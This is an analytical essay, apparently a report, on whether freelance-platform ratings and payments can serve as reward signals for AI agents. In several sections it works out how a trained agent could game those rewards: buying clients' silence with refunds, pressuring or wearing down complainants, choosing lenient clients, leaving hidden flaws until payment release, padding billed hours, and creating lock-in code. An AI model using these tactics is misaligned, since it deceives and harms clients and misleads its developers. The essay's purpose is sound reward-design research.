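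Nosko and Tadelis tested the measure in a field experiment on eBay. They moved sellers with higher scores on the measure up in some buyers' search results, and those buyers were more likely to come back and buy again. This is better evidence than a correlation with other ratings, because buyers decide for their own reasons whether to return.

However, the sellers couldn't see the measure, so they had little chance to adapt to it. An AI agent trained on the measure would adapt to it even if the developer kept the formula secret, because the update rule reinforces whatever raises the score.

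### How an agent could manage its clients

An agent trained on ratings can influence them in several ways that don't involve the work. It could plead with clients to rate it, or offer a refund to anyone who agrees not to leave a rating. It could also use long objections to wear down clients who complain. The table compares some of these tactics over 1,000 jobs. The numbers are invented, but the first two rows use the response rates from the example above.

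| Agent | Positive ratings | Negative ratings | Share positive | Positive ratings over all jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfies 80% of clients, no tactics | 480 | 10 | 98.0% | 48.0% |
| Satisfies 50%, no tactics | 300 | 25 | 92.3% | 30.0% |
| Satisfies 50%, buys the silence of 19 complainants | 300 | 6 | 98.0% | 30.0% |
| Satisfies 50%, gets 90% of satisfied clients to rate | 450 | 25 | 94.7% | 45.0% |
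| Satisfies 50%, does the same and wears down dissatisfied clients | 530 | 5 | 99.1% | 53.0% |

The weaker agent needs to silence 19 clients to match the better agent on the usual score. If each job costs $100, full refunds for those clients would cost $1,900 out of $100,000 in revenue. An agent rewarded only for ratings wouldn't count that as a loss, whereas one rewarded for money could refuse refunds it owes. A refund for bad work is fair to the client who gets it, but making it conditional on silence harms future clients, who see a record without the complaint.

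This tactic fails under Nosko and Tadelis's measure, as the third row shows, but pleading becomes more effective. The weaker agent gains 150 positive ratings by getting 90% of its satisfied clients to rate. To gain as many through better work, it would have to satisfy another 250 clients. Polite reminders do limited harm if every agent sends them, because the better agent's score would rise too. Pressing dissatisfied clients does more harm. In the last row, the agent presses its 500 dissatisfied clients until 80 of them leave a positive rating, and it overtakes an agent that does much better work.

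The measure also treats a negative rating the same as no rating. Very dissatisfied buyers on eBay were likely to complain, often about goods that had never arrived. Training on E alone would give the agent no extra reason to avoid such failures. Subtracting a penalty for each negative rating would fix that but would also bring back the incentive to buy silence.

Whether training encourages retaliation depends on how the developer sets it up. If each job is a separate episode, a bad rating that the agent gives after the client's rating is final can't change the reward for that job, so the agent has no incentive to give one. A warning before the client rates can change the reward. Retaliation after the fact can also raise the reward if it covers a long series of jobs, since later clients may see the agent's record and keep quiet. The same is true if the platform lets the two sides agree to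 withdraw their ratings. Upwork, Airbnb and Uber all have two-way ratings, and Holtz and Fradkin note in *Tit for Tat?* that platforms also use such ratings to remove bad participants, so a client who retaliation leaves with a bad rating could lose access to the platform.

Instead of letting the agent request ratings, a platform could ask a random sample of clients itself and pay them to answer, whatever rating they give. Fradkin and Holtz (2022), in *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?*, studied a similar experiment at Airbnb, in which guests got a coupon for reviewing listings that had no reviews yet. The extra reviews were more negative on average, as one would expect if unhappy guests had been staying silent. They didn't change the number of nights sold or improve the quality of later stays, so a platform may have little commercial reason to pay for them.

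A developer who needs an accurate measurement has a better reason to get a response from every client sampled. If 200 randomly chosen clients all answered honestly, the developer could estimate a satisfaction rate of 80% to within about 5.5 percentage points. Full response removes non-response bias but not the effect of the agent's earlier pressure on clients, so the developer would also have to check the agent's messages and penalize the agent for any that link a refund or further help to the rating.

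## Acceptance and payment on Mechanical Turk and in freelance escrow

A developer who distrusts ratings might reward an agent for getting paid instead, since approving a payment costs the client money and giving five stars doesn't. But the meaning of a payment record depends on the platform's rules. Some rules let clients keep good work without paying for it, and others release a client's money for work the client never looked at.

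### The rules on three platforms

Amazon Mechanical Turk was a marketplace for very small tasks, such as copying prices from a receipt for 20 cents, until Amazon closed it on September 30, 2026. Clients, whom Amazon called requesters, had up to 30 days to approve or reject a submission, after which the system approved it automatically. Under Amazon's *Participation Agreement*, a rejection canceled the payment, but the requester owned the work as soon as the worker had done it. Requesters agreed not to reject work "without good cause," but Amazon took no part in disputes. In its *FAQs*, Amazon told workers whose submissions were rejected that they could write to the requester. The agreement also barred workers from using automated methods in place of their own judgment, so the evidence from Mechanical Turk concerns human work.

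Mechanical Turk set a low standard for approval. Amazon's *Approving and rejecting work* advised requesters to reject work only when the worker had clearly made no effort, and not when the worker had misread the instructions. When the site closed, requesters had until October 30 to review the remaining submissions, and the system would approve any they had not reviewed, according to Amazon's *Closure FAQs* (2026).

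On Upwork, a client with a fixed-price contract puts the money into escrow before the work starts. According to Upwork's *Review and pay for fixed-price contracts and milestones*, the client has 14 days after the freelancer submits the work to approve it or request changes, and not responding counts as approval. If the client requests changes, a new 14-day period starts when the freelancer resubmits. The client can also pay less than the agreed amount or add a bonus. Upwork's *How payments for milestones and fixed-price contracts work* describes a five-day security hold after the release to guard against fraud. If the client asks for the escrowed money back, the freelancer has seven days to respond or dispute the request.

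On hourly contracts, the billing week runs from Monday through Sunday, and the client can dispute the hours from noon the next Monday until the end of Friday (UTC), according to Upwork's *How hourly contracts work*. After that, the money goes to the freelancer. Upwork accepts disputes about the hours billed but not about the quality of the work. A dissatisfied client can request a refund for up to 365 days, but the freelancer decides whether to grant it.

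Fiverr, where clients mostly order packaged services, gives them three days to respond to a delivery, or 14 if the order requires shipping. They can extend the review by up to five days at a time. If they do nothing, the order completes automatically, and after that only customer support can cancel it. Under Fiverr's *How order disputes work for clients*, support staff presume that a completed order is valid. If they do cancel it, the client loses the right to use the work, so a Fiverr client can't legally get work for free the way a Mechanical Turk requester could.

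An agent trained on payments could learn to exploit automatic release. It might deliver on the evening before a holiday weekend, so that a Fiverr order completes before the client opens the file. It might also send so many files that the client puts off reviewing them. The platform presumably records whether each client clicked "approve" or let the deadline pass, and a developer with access to that record could exclude the automatic releases. But clients who respond may differ from those who don't, so the remaining payments could have the same non-response bias as ratings.

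### When clients refuse to pay for good work

In *Can Reputation Discipline the Gig Economy?* (2020), Benson, Sojourner and Umyarov tested how much the rejection of work on Mechanical Turk depended on the requester. They used ratings from Turkopticon, an independent site where workers reviewed requesters. One research assistant picked tasks from requesters with good, bad or no ratings. A second did them without knowing the ratings, so the requester's reputation couldn't affect the second assistant's effort.

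| Requester's reputation | Tasks submitted | Rejected | Average days to a decision | Earnings per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 223 | 3 (1.3%) | 1.7 | $2.83 |
| None | 164 | 7 (4.3%) | 2.3 | $1.96 |
| Bad | 211 | 15 (7.1%) | 3.7 | $1.99 |

Requesters with bad ratings rejected the same person's work more than five times as often as requesters with good ratings did. If an agent had done these tasks and been trained on the payments, this gap in rejection rates would have counted as a difference in the quality of its work.

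The evidence that these requesters were cheating is indirect. There were only 25 rejections, and the requesters had posted different tasks. Badly rated requesters may have written worse instructions, causing the assistant to make more mistakes. Benson and colleagues found no significant correlation between the type of task and the requester's rating, but that doesn't rule out bad instructions. Nonpayment explained only about a fifth of the gap in hourly earnings. The rest arose because the lower-paying requesters' tasks took longer relative to what they paid.

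Their model explains why a requester who could take work for free might still pay. Let y be the value of a piece of work to the requester and w the promised wage. Let p be the share of workers who check ratings, and v the chance that any other worker knows the requester's record anyway. The discount factor δ is the weight that the requester puts on profits one period later. Paying is worthwhile if

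(p + v − p·v) · (y − w) / (1 − δ) ≥ y

The left side is the profit from all the workers a good record will attract, and the right side is the gain from taking one piece of work for free. Suppose the work is worth $1, the wage is 60 cents, δ is 0.8 and v is 0.2. If 55% of workers check ratings, the share that mentioned Turkopticon in the researchers' survey of 100 workers, the left side is $1.28 and the requester pays. If nobody checks, it falls to 40 cents and the requester does better by refusing to pay. Whether a worker gets paid can therefore depend on how many other workers check the requester's ratings.

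Benson and colleagues tested whether reputation attracts workers by creating 36 requesters and giving them good reviews, bad reviews or none on Turkopticon. The requesters with good reviews received work 84% faster than those with bad reviews. In all three groups, between 61% and 63% of submissions had no errors. The researchers had promised to pay everyone, so more than a third of the work they accepted contained an error.

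Honest clients can also reject work unfairly. In *Taking a HIT*, McInnis, Cosley and colleagues (2016) analyzed 1,092 comments by 391 American workers about Amazon's agreement. Of these comments, 437 dealt with rejection. The workers accepted that careless work deserved rejection, but they also described rejections caused by broken forms, unclear instructions and requesters' mistakes. One worker lost payment for skipping a translation section that the survey didn't contain. In its *Open Letter to Amazon Mturk*, Turkopticon complains of similar cases, including a requester who canceled a study at the last minute and rejected the submissions.

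These workers' accounts can't establish how common unfair rejection was, but they are better evidence of how workers adapted to it. McInnis and colleagues found that workers avoided unfamiliar requesters and preferred tasks with concrete instructions and clear criteria. An agent that could choose its jobs and was trained on payments would probably learn the same caution. New clients, and clients who can't describe exactly what they need, would then have trouble hiring it.

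Escrow makes it less common for good work to go unpaid, because the client has already deposited the money and the freelancer receives it unless the client objects in time. But freelancers are also paid for bad work more often, since some clients miss the deadline to object.

### What the price measures

A fixed price reflects the client's wealth and urgency, as well as expectations and bargaining. A bank might pay $5,000 for a logo, and a café $200 for one just as good. A client with a deadline tomorrow pays more than one who can wait. Benchmarks that score AI agents by the payouts for completed jobs have some of the same problem, because their scores partly depend on the client's circumstances.

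A task's price doesn't reliably measure the effort it takes. In the audit by Benson and colleagues, well-rated and badly rated requesters both advertised about 28 cents per task on average, but the badly rated requesters' tasks typically took the research assistant nearly twice as long. Benson and colleagues also cite an experiment by Mason and Watts (2010) in which higher pay brought in more work but not better work.

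Prices cause a problem in training. The update rule from the first section multiplies each change by R − b, the reward minus the average reward on the same task. If an agent attempts a $500 job many times and always earns $500, R − b is zero and the agent learns nothing. On a real platform it does each job only once, so the developer has to estimate b from other jobs. If that estimate is $300, R − b is +200 for a mediocre $500 website and −200 for an excellent $100 website.

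A developer could avoid this by using only the adjustment that the client makes after seeing the work:

reward = (amount paid − amount agreed) / amount agreed

If a client pays $400 on a $500 Upwork contract, the reward is −0.2, and if the client pays in full and adds a $50 bonus, it is +0.1. This is a better measure because the client has at least had a chance to look at the work. The reward would still depend on the client's generosity, and an agent could learn to ask for tips.

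Hourly pay is a worse reward because an agent earns more by taking longer. At $30 an hour, an agent that spends ten hours on a four-hour job earns $300 instead of $120. Upwork guarantees payment for tracked hours if, among other conditions, the screenshots relate to the contract, the freelancer describes the work in memos and activity levels are adequate. These conditions help catch a person who bills for time spent watching videos, but they would do little against an agent, which can produce relevant activity for hours at almost no cost.

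### Pay on incomplete measures

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied the same problem in employment contracts in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). In their model, a worker divides limited attention between several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure well. Strong incentives for the measurable tasks draw attention away from the others. A teacher paid by test scores, for example, may spend less time encouraging curiosity. Their main result was that the harder one task is to measure, the weaker the incentives should be for any task that competes with it for attention, and that in some cases a fixed wage is better than any bonus.

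George Baker, in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (1992), asked how strongly to reward a measure that differs from what the employer values. In a simplified version, a worker puts effort a₁ into a website's design and a₂ into its security. The true value is f₁a₁ + f₂a₂, the measure is g₁a₁ + g₂a₂, and the worker earns β for each unit of the measure. If effort costs the worker (a₁² + a₂²)/2, the worker will choose a₁ = βg₁ and a₂ = βg₂. The β that gives the highest true value after the cost of effort is

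β = (f₁g₁ + f₂g₂) / (g₁² + g₂²)

Suppose design and security are equally valuable, so f₁ = f₂ = 1, but payment responds only to design, so g₁ = 1 and g₂ = 0. The best β is then 1, and the worker puts all effort into design. The net value is 0.5, compared with 1 if the measure had captured both. If design were worthless to the client, the best β would be zero.

In Baker's analysis, a measure is a sound signal if the actions that raise it also raise the value of the work. Past correlation isn't enough, because skilled freelancers may be good at both design and security, even if improving the design does nothing for security.

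The advice to use weak incentives doesn't apply directly to AI agents. It works for people partly because many of them do careful work without extra pay. A language model may also be careful because of its earlier training. But halving every payment in the reward doesn't change which behavior earns the most, so with enough updates the agent would still tend toward that behavior. To get the effect of a weak incentive, a developer would have to stop training early or combine a small weight on payment with rewards that depend on the hidden work.

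### A flaw that stays hidden until the money is released

Suppose an agent has built a website for $500 and could fix a security flaw for $20 worth of computing. If the flaw stays, it will eventually cost the client $2,000. There is a 3% chance that the client finds it before the platform releases the payment, in which case the client refuses to pay. Fixing the flaw saves the agent

0.03 × $500 = $15

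in expected payment and costs $20. An agent that maximizes its payments minus its costs will leave the flaw, which makes it $5 better off and the client $2,000 worse off. It would fix the flaw only if the chance of discovery were above 4%.

Refusing to pay is also a harsher response than many clients would choose. On Upwork, a client who found the flaw could request changes. The agent would then make the $20 repair and collect the full $500, so leaving the flaw would cost it only 60 cents on average (3% of $20). If clients respond this way, the agent always does better by waiting for a complaint.

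The agent would learn this only slowly in training. By the formula used earlier to compare two agents' ratings, reliably detecting a $5 difference would take about 2,300 jobs with the flaw left in and another 2,300 with it fixed. Such small incentives might have little effect in a short training run but a large effect in a long one.

### Is money more honest than stars?

The best argument for using payments as a reward signal is that approving bad work costs the client money. On the platform that Filippas and colleagues studied, clients lost nothing by giving high public scores to workers they would never rehire. They would presumably have been less willing to approve a $500 payment for the same work.

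That advantage only applies to things the client knows. A client who sincerely approves a website with a hidden flaw still rewards the wrong behavior. Payments also give clients a reason to lie that ratings usually don't. On a $500 job, a client saves $500 by rejecting good work but gains little by giving it one star. On small jobs, clients may instead accept poor work, because paying $50 can be easier than arguing about it.

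Repeat business is more convincing evidence than acceptance or payment. A client who hires the same agent again six months later has had time to see how the first website held up and is free to go elsewhere. Nosko and Tadelis similarly used buyers' return to eBay to test their measure of seller quality. But many clients need only one website, so the evidence would be sparse as well as slow. An agent trained on repeat business could also write code that only it can maintain, which would bring clients back whether or not they were satisfied.

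### Longer waits, warranties, deposits and dispute panels

One possible repair is to hold the money for longer. If the client is equally likely to find the flaw on any day, a 3% chance over 14 days implies the following:

| Time before the payment is final | Chance that the client finds the flaw | Expected payment saved by fixing it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days, as on Fiverr | 0.65% | $3.25 |
| 14 days, as on Upwork | 3.0% | $15.00 |
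| 30 days, the limit on Mechanical Turk | 6.3% | $31.60 |
| 1 year | 54.8% | $274 |

Nineteen days would be enough for this flaw. A flaw that cost $100 to fix would need about 103 days. It would probably need more in practice, since clients tend to look most closely in the first few days. Human freelancers can't easily wait that long for their money. An agent's developer could, but the agent may have changed a lot by the time the reward arrives.

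A warranty avoids the wait because the client pays at once and gets the money back if a defect appears. Fiverr Pro, Fiverr's tier for business clients, has such a guarantee for eligible managed services, and clients can request a refund within 14 days of completion. With a three-day review, the total is 17 days. Fixing the flaw would then save the agent about $18, still slightly less than the fix costs. A one-year warranty would be enough to make the fix worthwhile. But if the warranty refunds only the $500 price, the agent has no reason to spend more than that on a repair, even one that saves the client $2,000. The developer would also have to subtract each refund from the reward for the original job. Otherwise the warranty would cost the company money without changing what the agent learns.

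A deposit puts more than the price at risk. If the agent's operator loses a deposit D whenever the client finds a flaw, fixing this one is worthwhile if

0.03 × ($500 + D) ≥ $20

which requires a deposit of about $167. That is affordable, but it only works for cheap repairs. For the agent to make every repair that costs less than the $2,000 it saves the client, the deposit would have to be about $66,000 on a $500 job. A large deposit also gives a dishonest client more to gain from a false complaint, especially if the client receives the money.

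Someone would then have to judge the complaints. For fixed-price contracts, Upwork first proposes a resolution, which isn't binding, according to its *How to respond if a freelancer files a payment dispute*. If the two sides still disagree, they have seven days to agree to outside arbitration and pay for it, usually splitting the fee. The arbitrator's decision is final. According to Upwork, if only one side pays, that side receives the money in escrow. A company with thousands of agents could pay the fee every time, while a client with $100 at stake might give up. The agent would then collect its payment, and its reward, without anyone having judged the work.

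The bigger limitation is that clients can't dispute a flaw they haven't found. A developer could ask the same experts to inspect a random sample of finished jobs. If they inspected 10% of jobs and caught 80% of flaws like this one, the chance of finding such a flaw would rise from 3% to about 10.8%, and fixing it would save the agent about $54. At $100 per inspection, this would add $10 to the average cost of a job. The experts could also look for harm to people other than the client, which payments don't reflect. The reward would then depend partly on which expert inspected the job, since some are stricter than others.

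## How the same work earns different ratings from different clients

Clients, like expert inspectors, differ in how strict they are. A simple model splits each rating into three parts:

rating = q + γ + ε

Here q is the quality of the work. The rater effect γ is positive for a lenient client and negative for a strict one, and ε is noise, such as the client's mood that day. An agent's average rating is q plus the average γ of its clients plus the average noise. The average noise shrinks toward zero as ratings accumulate, but the average rater effect may not.

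If the platform assigns clients at random, every agent gets about the same mix of lenient and strict ones. Differences between clients then shift every agent's average by roughly the same amount and leave the ranking intact. If agents and clients choose each other, each average also reflects how lenient that agent's own clients are, and collecting more ratings doesn't remove this bias.

### An example with two kinds of client

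Suppose lenient clients give five stars to adequate work 95% of the time and strict clients 60% of the time. An adequate agent with an even mix of clients gets five stars on 77.5% of its jobs. If it moves to a mix with 90% lenient clients, its share rises to

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%

with no change in the work. To gain those 14 points from its original clients by doing better work, it would have to raise the strict clients' five-star rate from 60% to 88%.

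The table adds a better agent, which gets five stars from 98% of lenient clients and 80% of strict ones.

| Agent | Lenient clients | Five-star share |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate, even mix | 50% | 77.5% |
| Adequate, mostly lenient clients | 90% | 91.5% |
| Better, even mix | 50% | 89.0% |
| Better, mostly strict clients | 10% | 81.8% |

The adequate agent overtakes the better one in ratings by changing which clients it works for. Assigning clients at random would keep this error small. Across 100 randomly assigned jobs, the share of lenient clients typically varies by about 5 percentage points, which changes the five-star share by less than 2 points.

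An agent could learn to select lenient clients without any concept of leniency. If the reward is 1 for five stars and 0 otherwise, and the developer subtracts the overall average of 0.775, adequate work averages a reward of +0.175 with a lenient client and −0.175 with a strict one. If accepting the job is one of the agent's actions, training will make it accept more jobs whose postings resemble those of lenient clients.

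### How much raters differ

*Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (Ward, Jones and Bornmann, 2026) analyzed 239,521 ratings of biomedical papers by experts, who called each paper good, very good or exceptional. Differences in how severely the experts rated explained 26% of the variation in ratings, and differences between the papers explained 18%. When the analysis also accounted for experts valuing features such as novelty differently, severity and these preferences together explained 61% of the variation, while papers and journals explained 7%.

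These shares probably overstate the problem for ordinary freelance work. The experts mostly chose papers that were already good, which left little variation in quality. They also labeled the papers' features themselves, so some of the apparent differences in taste may be differences in labeling. But clients who choose among top-rated agents face a similarly narrow range of quality.

*Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) applies the model to an AI agent that conducts video job interviews. Human reviewers scored 2,611 recordings between March and August 2026. A reviewer who joined in May gave scores 0.79 standard deviations lower than a colleague who scored the same batches. From early May to August the agent improved by 0.48 standard deviations, but the change in reviewers lowered the average by 0.34, so the raw scores rose by only 0.13. A developer relying on the raw scores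 would have missed most of the improvement.

The new reviewer was 1.40 standard deviations stricter about delays in the agent's replies but only 0.13 stricter about the structure of the conversation. That reviewer flagged critical failures less often. Adjusting all of a reviewer's scores by a single leniency number would therefore overcorrect some and undercorrect others.

AI graders also differ in how harshly they score. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports that the severity of 12 AI judges spanned 219 points on an essay scale from 0 to 1,000.

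### Race and gender

A client's leniency can also depend on who did the work. If most clients share a prejudice, random assignment won't cancel it.

Botelho, Jun, Humes and DeCelles studied such a case on a home-services platform in the United States and Canada in *Scale dichotomization reduces customer racial discrimination and income inequality*, published in *Nature* in 2025. Franklin gives the main figures in *Racial earning gap in gig work eliminated through new rating system*. The data covered 100,759 jobs and 69,971 ratings. Under a five-star scale, white workers averaged 4.79 stars and non-white workers 4.72. Non-white workers earned 91 cents for every dollar that white workers earned. Because the platform used ratings to set pay, a developer who replaced ratings with payments as the reward signal would have kept the bias.

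The platform then switched to thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings without announcing it, and the gaps in ratings and income disappeared. On the new scale, white workers got positive ratings 95.9% of the time and non-white workers 95.4%.

A coarser scale could also have hidden a real difference in quality, so the field data alone don't prove that the original gap was bias. The researchers' experiments are stronger evidence, because participants rated identical work and the racial gap was still larger with five stars. *A Simple Way to Reduce Racial Discrimination in Online Ratings* reports that the experiments also tested a five-star scale with an instruction to consider only whether the performance was good or bad. This instruction raised the ratings that participants with stronger racist beliefs gave non-white workers. The number of options may therefore matter less than what clients think they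 are rating. The research covered only male workers.

Hannák, Wagner and colleagues (2017), in *Bias in Online Freelance Marketplaces*, collected profiles of 3,707 workers on TaskRabbit, a site for household jobs, and 9,788 on Fiverr. They asked people to label the workers' race and gender from profile photos, then compared workers with similar experience. On TaskRabbit, which used thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, workers labeled white averaged 98% positive ratings and those labeled Black averaged 97%, a small but statistically significant gap.

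On Fiverr, white workers averaged 3.3 stars and Black workers 3.0. These averages are low because they seem to include workers without ratings as zeros. Black workers also had 38% fewer reviews than comparable white workers, so part of the gap may reflect missing ratings. Hannák and colleagues couldn't observe the quality of the work and don't claim to know what caused the differences.

One study found slightly higher ratings for women than for men on Fiverr and no significant difference on TaskRabbit. Bairathi, Lambrecht and Zhang (2023), in *Gender disparity in online reputation*, had a better comparison because the platform they studied collected both public and private ratings. Among freelancers with the same private rating, men got higher public ratings than women. The researchers suggest this happens because clients expect men to be more confrontational after criticism. Private ratings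 can also be biased, so this method may miss some of the disparity.

An AI agent has no race or gender, but the name and face on its profile can suggest both. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, simulated how training could affect the identity a model presents. They had 60 artificial raters with built-in preferences compare answers signed with names that suggested a gender and a race. They then trained a language model on the results with direct preference optimization, which makes the preferred answer in each pair more probable. The model started with an even mix of signatures and ended up using the kind the raters favored with probability 0.96. An agent that can choose its own profile might likewise learn to adopt whatever identity clients rate most generously.

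### Choosing clients and jobs

Clients may give high ratings because they forgive flaws or because they can't see them. An agent trained on ratings is rewarded either way, but clients who lack the expertise to spot flaws are more likely to end up with a website that fails later.

*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* suggests that language models can already choose work strategically. In its simulated market, agents decided which jobs to bid on, what to charge and when to improve their skills instead of bidding. Agents prompted to assess their own skills, their rivals and their long-term plans won 1.5 times the market share of agents with standard prompts. The simulation had no lenient or strict clients, and reputations depended on measured performance. But an agent that can identify profitable jobs could probably also identify lenient clients if it had their rating histories.

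Declining hard jobs has a similar effect. An agent that gets five stars on 90% of easy jobs and 50% of hard ones will get them on 70% of jobs if half are hard, but on 86% if only one in ten is. Declining is useful when the agent would do the job badly, but it also raises the agent's rating when no other agent could do the job as well. Cursor's coding agent, for example, learned to avoid risky edits.

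An agent can also tailor its work to what each client is likely to check. Suppose it has time either to write tests for a website's checkout or to polish the front page. A programmer may run the tests, but a pastry shop owner probably won't. If the job posting shows which kind of client wrote it, the agent can learn to write tests only for the programmer and get five stars from both. Some language models trained on user approval have similarly learned to target vulnerable users.

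In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) simulated a market where buyers couldn't tell which treatment they needed. GPT-5.1 agents played both buyers and sellers. A seller knew whether a buyer's problem was big or small and could choose a cheap treatment, which cost 2 and fixed only small problems, or a thorough one, which cost 6 and fixed both. In the version without rules, a seller could provide the cheap treatment and charge for the thorough one. A buyer with a small problem would see it solved and have no reason to complain.

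Sellers given no goal or told to be self-interested tended to cheat when they could. Letting buyers recognize sellers over 16 rounds had small and inconsistent effects on honesty. Each buyer knew only their own history with a seller, so public ratings might work better, though not against overcharging that buyers never notice.

### Assigning clients at random

Random assignment removes the advantage of choosing lenient clients or easy jobs. It requires a platform that controls who works for whom and records every assignment. If agents can decline assigned jobs, the evaluator has to count those refusals, or agents will regain that advantage by turning down strict clients. Clients who never leave a rating cause a similar selection problem.

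When work is assigned to clients at random, their scores can be useful even if they use the rating scale in very different ways. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (2018) considers reviewers who each convert quality into a score by an unknown rule, which might even be adversarial as long as better work never gets a lower score. If each reviewer gets one randomly chosen item, a method that uses the scores can still beat every method that uses only rankings, though the improvement may be small.

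Random assignment doesn't stop tailoring, because the agent can still study the client after it gets the job. It also prevents useful matching. A client who wants a literal translation should be able to choose an agent that translates literally, and the higher rating would then reflect real value. A platform could preserve most of this matching by assigning only a small sample of jobs at random and using the ratings from those jobs for evaluation.

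### Estimating each client's leniency

A statistical model can estimate how strictly each client rates by comparing clients who rated the same agents. Suppose client X gives agent A five stars and agent B four, while client Y gives B three stars and agent C four. Y rated B one star lower than X did, so Y's four stars for C correspond to five from X, the same rating X gave A.

This requires knowing who gave each rating and having enough overlap to connect the raters through agents they have both rated. Zhang and Esposito add that work must not be assigned to raters based on its difficulty, and that each rater's severity must stay constant. In their data, the gap between the two main reviewers ranged from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations across batches, which was steady enough to track the agent's progress over months but not to judge a single batch.

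Freelance data would be harder to correct. Clients usually rate different jobs, so a client who posts hard jobs can look strict. A client who has given only one rating provides almost no evidence of how lenient they are. When Ward and colleagues restricted their data to papers with at least two judges and judges with at least two papers, the estimated differences in severity shrank.

A developer can't detect a bias that all the raters share, however much their ratings overlap. Ferrara and colleagues prove that comparisons can determine how biased raters are relative to one another, but not their average bias. If every client prefers agents with a certain kind of name, the ratings look the same as they would if those agents did better work. The developer has to decide on other grounds whether that preference should count.

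Uber uses a simpler correction and excludes ratings from riders who consistently rate low. In the two-type example, this would leave only the lenient clients and raise the adequate agent to 95% and the better one to 98%. Because strict clients provide most of the information about which agent is better, excluding them would increase the number of ratings a buyer needs to tell the agents apart from about 160 per agent to about 585, by the earlier sample-size formula.

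### Using coarser scales

Switching to thumbs up or down requires only a new rating form, not rater identities or clients who have rated the same agents. It reduces rater effects if clients agree on what is acceptable but disagree about what deserves five stars. The gap that remained on TaskRabbit suggests that it doesn't always remove bias. It also hides differences among good agents. A buyer would need about 5,300 ratings of each agent to distinguish positive rates of 96% and 97%.

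Botelho and colleagues suggest asking several yes-or-no questions with clear criteria when a platform needs more detail. The interview data support this, since Zhang and Esposito's two main reviewers agreed on whether the video had frozen but disagreed on how long a pause was too long. A platform could likewise ask a client whether the checkout worked on a phone. The questions need to cover what the client cares about, because an agent trained on the answers would have little reason to work on anything else. Even then, clients can't report flaws they are unable to check.

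### Comparing work within one client

If the same client rates two agents on the same job, subtracting one rating from the other cancels the client's general leniency:

(q₁ + γ + ε₁) − (q₂ + γ + ε₂) = (q₁ − q₂) + (ε₁ − ε₂)

The client has to review two pieces of work, and someone has to pay for the second. That is expensive with human freelancers but may be affordable with agents. The client should also say which version they prefer, because if both websites were adequate, a lenient client would give both five stars about 90% of the time.

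A developer could approximate this in training by subtracting each client's past average from the reward. In the two-type example, adequate work would then earn zero on average from either kind of client, which removes the incentive to seek lenient ones. The better agent would earn +0.03 per job from lenient clients and +0.20 from strict ones, so training would favor seeking strict clients. The method needs several past ratings from each client. An agent could also exploit it by seeking clients whose earlier freelancers did poor work, since those clients' averages would be low even if they weren't strict.

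Comparisons within one client still miss hidden flaws and reflect that client's tastes. Ferrara and colleagues also trained models on 30,847 comparisons by real people, and ordinary preference training made the answers longer. Their correction removed about half of the increase, but they first had to specify length as the attribute to correct.

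## How freelancers and sellers game their scores

People who depend on a platform score sometimes try to raise it in ways that have nothing to do with better work. Freelancers bargain with clients over ratings and drop contracts that might end badly. Some Amazon sellers pay strangers to buy and praise their products. People who use these tactics spend time and money and risk losing their accounts, but an AI agent may not face the same limits.

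### A score that freelancers couldn't work out

Rahman (2021), in *The Invisible Cage*, examined how freelancers coped when a labor platform began scoring them by secret rules. The study drew on more than three years of interviews, archival data and Rahman's observations as a registered user. Rahman doesn't name the platform, but Bellesia, Mattarelli and Bertolotti (2023), in *Algorithms and their Affordances*, identify it as Upwork.

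Nearly every freelancer had close to five stars under the old system, so the platform introduced an opaque algorithm to tell them apart. In a summary for the Marxist Sociology Blog, *Opaque algorithms are creating an invisible cage for platform workers* (2021), Rahman describes freelancers whose scores fell after projects where they could find nothing wrong, and who had no way to appeal. One of the most successful compared the score to a grade with unknown criteria and asked, "how are you supposed to improve?" Freelancers who thought they had worked out the rules couldn't confirm it, because the algorithm had changed or seemed to treat others differently.

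Gaskell reports in *How We Respond To Being Judged By Algorithms At Work* that highly rated freelancers who relied on the platform for income tended to experiment with ways to raise their scores after a drop, and to limit what they did on the platform if their scores hadn't dropped. Top performers were no better than others at figuring out how the algorithm worked. Freelancers who didn't depend on the platform looked for work elsewhere, though no other site gave them the same access to clients.

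Some freelancers also asked clients to deal with them off the platform, which could get their accounts suspended. Gaskell treats this as a way of holding back, whereas Rahman's summary links it to dependent freelancers whose scores had fallen. Either way, the platform gets no rating for the job. If an agent could move its difficult clients off the platform, its record would contain ratings only from the easy ones.

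An agent could learn to turn down work even without any anxiety about its score. Suppose its developer rewards it at the end of each month based on the score on its profile. Once that score reaches 100%, another job can only lower the score or leave it unchanged, so the agent does best by declining. Rewarding each completed job separately would avoid this problem.

### Bargaining over ratings

Cameron and Rahman (2022), in *Expanding the Locus of Resistance*, studied a freelance platform they call FindWork, using message records from 200 projects in 2013 and 2014 and interviews with freelancers and clients. Some freelancers refused to start work until the client promised five stars. One offered a very low price in return for a guaranteed perfect rating. The platform prohibited such requests, but freelancers believed nobody was monitoring their messages.

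Others split a project into several contracts, each with its own rating. One game developer waited until the client had praised the work so far, then suggested that they close the contract, rate each other, and continue under a new one. This gave the developer an extra rating and control over its timing. An agent could similarly ask for its rating right after an impressive demonstration, before anyone has tested the software.

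A freelancer who had spent more than 20 hours on an Android app couldn't finish it, and the client threatened to leave a bad rating. The freelancer refunded eight hours' pay but withheld the source code until the client gave five stars. The client got some usable code, and future clients saw a five-star rating for an unfinished app.

Freelancers also canceled contracts they expected to end badly. One gave up the pay for 20 hours of work because a client who hasn't paid can't leave a rating.

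### What Upwork publishes now

Upwork's Job Success Score is much less mysterious than the score Rahman studied. Upwork's *How is my Job Success Score calculated* gives this high-level formula:

score = (successful outcomes − negative outcomes) / total outcomes

Upwork calculates the score every day over the last 6, 12 and 24 months and shows the best of the three. It calls 90% or more excellent and warns that freelancers below 79% may struggle to find work. Jobs with higher earnings count for more. A job also counts as successful if the client is still paying more than 90 days after the first payment, even if the client never leaves feedback. Every 90 days with a payment adds the weight of another job, up to a total of eight.

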